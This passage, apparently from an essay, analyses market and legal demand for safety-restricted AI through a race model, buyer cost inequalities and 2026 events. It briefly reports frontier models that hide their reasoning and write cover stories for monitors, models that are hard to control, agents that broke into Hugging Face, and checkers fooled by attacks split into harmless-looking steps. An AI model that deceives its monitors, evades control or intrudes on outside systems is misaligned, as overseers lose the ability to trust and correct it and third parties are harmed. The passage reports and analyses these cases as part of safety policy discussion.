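Competition between developers adds to the pressure from buyers. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its AI works without disaster. Each team values a disaster at 0, its own disaster-free win at 1, and a rival's disaster-free win at 1 minus the team's "enmity" towards that rival.

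Suppose two teams know each other's skill, with the leader ahead by 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.5, the other team can win by choosing slightly less than 0.3, which gives it an expected value of almost 0.3. Letting the leader win would be worth only 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so the second team cuts its precautions and overtakes. The leader can prevent this by lowering its own safety to 0.4, where the second team no longer gains from overtaking. This leaves a 60% chance of disaster, although both teams would have preferred the leader to win with full precautions.

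The leader's safety level in this example is its lead divided by the enmity, up to a maximum of 1. If the teams were complete enemies, that level would drop to 0.2. If enmity were 0.2 or less, the leader could take every precaution.

The same arithmetic shows why evidence on the size of the alignment tax matters. If precautions slowed the teams down only half as much, the leader could choose a safety level of 0.8, and the chance of disaster would fall to 20%. If precautions didn't slow anyone down, which would be the equivalent of the parity claim, neither team could gain by skipping them.

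In a model by Robert Trager and colleagues, developers who can make AI safe more cheaply may use part of the saving to build a more capable and riskier system, much as a driver with better brakes may drive faster. The danger might then fall by less than the drop from 60% to 20% implies.

Armstrong and colleagues also find that the danger can grow with the number of teams, and that it grows as teams learn more about one another. A team that knows it is only slightly behind can see that a small cut in safety would put it in front. Their model assumes that coming first is decisive. That assumption doesn't suit the market for bookkeeping software, but it is more realistic if the first company with a very powerful AI could use that AI to stay ahead of everyone else.

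### What a buyer has to weigh

Most buyers aren't racing anybody. Suppose a company can choose between a restricted system and an unrestricted one at the same price. It does better with the restricted system when

value of the task × success gap < buyer's share of the loss × loss × harm gap

The success gap is how much more often the unrestricted system completes the task, and the harm gap is how much more often it causes a loss. The buyer's share is the part of that loss that the buyer bears.

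Suppose each task is worth $100, and the unrestricted system succeeds 2 percentage points more often but causes a $10,000 loss 0.1 percentage points more often. By choosing the restricted system, the buyer gives up $2 per task and prevents $10 of expected losses. That is worthwhile for the buyer if they would have paid more than 20% of those losses. If the success gap were 30 points, the buyer would give up $30 per task to prevent the same $10, which would not be worthwhile even if they would have paid all of the losses.

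A buyer who pays only 10% of the losses will choose the unrestricted system even when the success gap is 2 points, because the restricted system saves the buyer $1 per task but costs the buyer $2. Yet the restricted system would leave everyone together $8 better off per task. A law that made the buyer pay for all the harm would lead the buyer to choose the restricted system. When the gap is 30 points, the buyer would choose the unrestricted system even under that law, and on these numbers the buyer should, because that system is better for everyone overall.

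The cost of any extra computing also goes on the left-hand side. If the unrestricted system costs $1 per task to run, filters that add about a quarter to that cost raise the required share from 20% to about 22%. A sparse language model that needs 100 times as much computing adds $99 per task, which is too much for it to compete.

A company can't pay more than it has, so if one worth $1 billion causes $100 billion of damage, it bears at most 1% of the loss, whatever the law says about liability. Buyers therefore have the least financial reason to prevent the worst accidents. Regulators may have to require precautions, because the threat of lawsuits won't be enough.

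When a readable model performs as well as a black box on loan records, the success gap is close to zero, so even a small safety benefit should be enough for an informed buyer to choose it. But the studies of doctors, managers and apartment buyers described earlier leave it unclear how large the harm gap is in practice. If the harm gap is also zero, a lender has no financial reason to prefer the readable model.

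### How far the comparison with readable models goes

Interpretable models do well at predicting loan outcomes and rearrests largely because noise limits how accurate any model can be. Noise sets no such limit on mathematical proofs or computer programs, so a system that reasons better will find more correct proofs. Mills notes that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. A safer system that couldn't find that proof would not have satisfied a mathematician who wanted it.

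No system can succeed more than 100% of the time, so restricted systems can nearly catch up on easy tasks. Suppose unrestricted systems complete a bookkeeping task 70% of the time this year and 99% in two years, while restricted systems go from 40% to 98%. The gap shrinks from 30 points to 1. With the same $100 task and $10 of preventable losses, the share of those losses that the buyer must bear to prefer the restricted system falls from an impossible 300% to 10%. Restricted systems could therefore keep winning older tasks while staying behind on the newest ones.

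A lender also asks the same question about every applicant, so an analyst can spend months preparing columns for it, and an inspector can read every curve. A general assistant gets requests that its developers didn't anticipate, so they can't write a complete specification or check each kind of answer in advance. They could restrict it to a fixed set of tasks, as with the DNA screener, but it would lose the advantage of generality.

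Loan defaults are easy to count, and nobody disputes much about what counts as one. Rare harm from an AI agent takes far longer to measure than a difference in capability. Suppose a buyer tries out two systems and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between them. These are roughly the numbers of tasks each system would have to attempt:

| Difference to detect | Tasks needed per system |
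|---|---|
| Success of 90% against 60% | 30 |
| Success of 90% against 88% | 3,800 |
| Harm in 0.2% of tasks against 0.1% | 23,500 |

A buyer will usually find out that a restricted system is less capable long before finding out whether it is safer. A developer that builds a safer product therefore needs a way to prove it, such as a certificate or an outside audit. Otherwise, the buyer may assume the product is no safer than its competitors.

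Tests may also become less informative as models improve. According to Mills's sources, the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning or write a "cover story" to satisfy human monitors. A loan-default model can pass a test for the wrong reasons, as the pneumonia network did, but it doesn't recognise the test and change its behaviour in response.

The comparison is more encouraging for restricted AI when it comes to who bears the harm from mistakes. Lenders and courts bear little of the harm from their own mistakes, but a company whose AI agent deletes its customer records bears much of the loss. The company therefore has a much stronger reason to want an agent that asks before deleting things than a court had to want a readable alternative to COMPAS.

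Other accidents harm outsiders. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models that had no say in how OpenAI restricted those agents. A buyer who compares only its own costs would ignore such harm unless it faced legal liability or damage to its reputation. More of the demand for constrained systems therefore has to come from the law in these cases, but the laws described earlier rarely require a readable model, even for decisions about loans or parole.

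### Signs of demand in 2026

In September 2026 Microsoft published a draft *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* for its own models that ranks human control above capability. *Microsoft Drafts Code Of Conduct To Keep Its AI Under Human Control* (Reuters, 2026) reports that under the draft a model must never resist correction or shutdown, must communicate in ways people can understand, and must count any violation of the code as a failure. An agent that finished a task by evading a security check would therefore fail under the code, even if it passed an ordinary test.

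Microsoft's draft code of conduct shows that a very large supplier thinks it can afford to advertise restrictions, and perhaps that it expects customers to like them, but not that customers will pay for them. The draft runs to 37 pages and will guide models only from 2027, according to *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026). It covers the models Microsoft makes but not those it hosts for other developers, as *Microsoft's AI Code Of Conduct Puts You Second* (Hennis, 2026) points out. A customer who finds Microsoft's own model too cautious can rent a competitor's model from Microsoft, which would still earn something from the sale. Figures on how many customers Microsoft's models lose this way would be good evidence of what its restrictions cost, but only Microsoft would have them.

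On 12 June the US government made a different kind of demand, ordering Anthropic to suspend all access by foreign nationals to its models Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order applied even to foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's employees. Anthropic said it could comply only by turning off both models for everyone (Xinhua, *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models*, 2026). The government lifted the order on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would start restoring access the next day. *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Claude models after cybersecurity alarm* (ABC News, 2026) ties the ban to cybersecurity concerns. Miller (2026) reports in *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* that the Commerce Department lifted it after reviewing national security concerns.

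Buyers didn't ask for this restriction, but it shows that a government can suddenly make a very capable model unavailable. A company that earned $10,000 a day from work done with Fable 5 would have lost about $190,000 over those 19 days if it had no substitute. Such a company might pay something for a less capable model that governments had no reason to withdraw. But choosing a supplier that cares about safety evidently doesn't guarantee uninterrupted service, since Anthropic describes itself as a safety company and its two models still became unavailable. Many customers would probably keep a second capable model in reserve instead, which wouldn't increase demand for safety-constrained models.

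Illinois has created a slower and more durable kind of legal demand. A July 2026 summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster describes the state's new law as the first to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. Audits could help with the measurement problem, since an auditor can examine thousands of cases that no single customer would see. They also make it harder for a developer to save money by secretly skipping precautions. But an audit requirement doesn't oblige a developer to sell restricted models. Like Rudin's proposal that sellers of black boxes report how well readable models perform, it works only if somebody acts on the information. The first audits are more than a year away, so it is too early to know what buyers will do with them.

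The strongest demand for restriction in late 2026 seems to come from people who build the models. Mills, writing for Axios in November, spoke to more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI. They said many employees no longer believe the companies' strongest unreleased models can be released safely. These models are far more powerful than the public ones and have been difficult, perhaps impossible, to control in internal tests. Some employees think researchers can solve the control problem, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

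The companies have accepted some of the expense of safety constraints. OpenAI said it had adopted safety requirements that could delay releases. Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back "even when it costs us", and that it had delayed training a recent model to improve security. These are the companies' own statements, and several employees told Mills they feared that executives would put profits first. Still, delaying training is expensive, so it is better evidence of commitment to safety than a published principle.

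The buyer's inequality assumes that a restricted version of the system exists and works, but according to Mills's sources, researchers haven't found a way to control the most advanced models. Without a slightly less capable but safe version to offer, the developer of such a model may have to choose between withholding it and releasing something it can't control.

### A niche and the frontier

For restricted AI, "holding its place" can mean keeping a niche, where some people still choose it for some tasks. It can also mean displacing the frontier, so that the most capable systems in use, and the money spent on developing them, are subject to the restriction too.

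Interpretable models have kept a niche in hospitals and courts. Safety-constrained AI has good prospects of keeping a similar niche where the task is narrow, it succeeds almost as often as less constrained systems, and a mistake would be expensive for the buyer. DNA screening is a plausible case, as is the control of power grids and water supplies, which Dalrymple and colleagues single out as an important use for guaranteed-safe systems. An operator that would lose a lot of money in a blackout has reason to accept a slightly less efficient controller.

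Microsoft has similar plans. *Towards Humanist Superintelligence* describes the advanced systems Microsoft AI wants as focused on particular problems, tending towards particular fields and limited in autonomy. The company also judges its flagship reasoning model, MAI-Thinking-1, partly against others of similar size. *Building a hill-climbing machine* calls it a medium-sized model, among the strongest "in its weight class", and reports that people preferred its answers to those of Anthropic's Sonnet 4.6 in blind comparisons. Comparing models of similar size is a sensible way to sell one, and many customers don't need the largest. But the new code had not taken effect when Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1, so the results don't show how obeying the code will affect performance.

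A niche can also bring in too little money to pay for training new models. A company that made $500 million a year from screening DNA couldn't finance a $10 billion training run. It might not need to, because it could put its verifier around a model that somebody else had trained. Its safety would then depend on whether the verifier could handle each new model, and its prices would depend on a supplier with other priorities.

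The Scientist AI has an unusual advantage because every company that buys an agent could also buy a Scientist AI to check it, so its market would grow along with the market for agents. But a checker has to understand what it is checking. If an agent plans an attack in steps that each look harmless, a much less capable checker may approve all of them. A Scientist AI might therefore need nearly as much investment as the agents, or more if Gwern is right that tools learn less well than agents.

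Restricted AI could displace the most capable unrestricted systems if it matched them on the hardest tasks, but no restriction described so far has been shown to allow this. Alternatively, all the leading developers could accept the same restriction, so that none loses customers to another. Several of their leaders asked for something like this in September 2026. Herrera (2026), in *Microsoft AI chief*, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wanted companies in democratic countries to agree on common safety standards that would limit the pace of unchecked progress. He also promised independent evaluators permanent, employee-like access to Anthropic. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, called on companies to disclose their models' capabilities to responsible third parties.

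The race model gives some support to using a third party. In that model, teams become more reckless when they learn how skilled their rivals are, so a company should be more willing to disclose its skill to an independent evaluator than to its competitors. Certificates of the kind Dalrymple and colleagues propose could also help, because they would let rivals check each other's safety without having to trust each other. Dalrymple and colleagues compare this to the inspections that made some nuclear treaties possible. A certificate could reveal how safe a system is without disclosing its capabilities.

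None of this was in place by late 2026. Suleyman told Herrera that companies had discussed embedded evaluators for years without settling who would be neutral enough or what the evaluators would do. AI executives have said an agreement to slow down would need the government's consent, because US antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors. That same weekend, President Trump dismissed the warnings about AI as exaggerated. An agreement among American companies would also leave developers elsewhere free to continue, which is why Dalrymple and colleagues say technical solutions are not enough unless the whole world adopts them.

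In the debate at Anthropic and OpenAI, some people Mills spoke to want the companies to keep their best models for internal use and sell narrower products based on them, for business, science or mathematics. Customers would then be able to buy only restricted systems from these companies. But Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Each company could still use its strongest model for its own research, including research on the next model.
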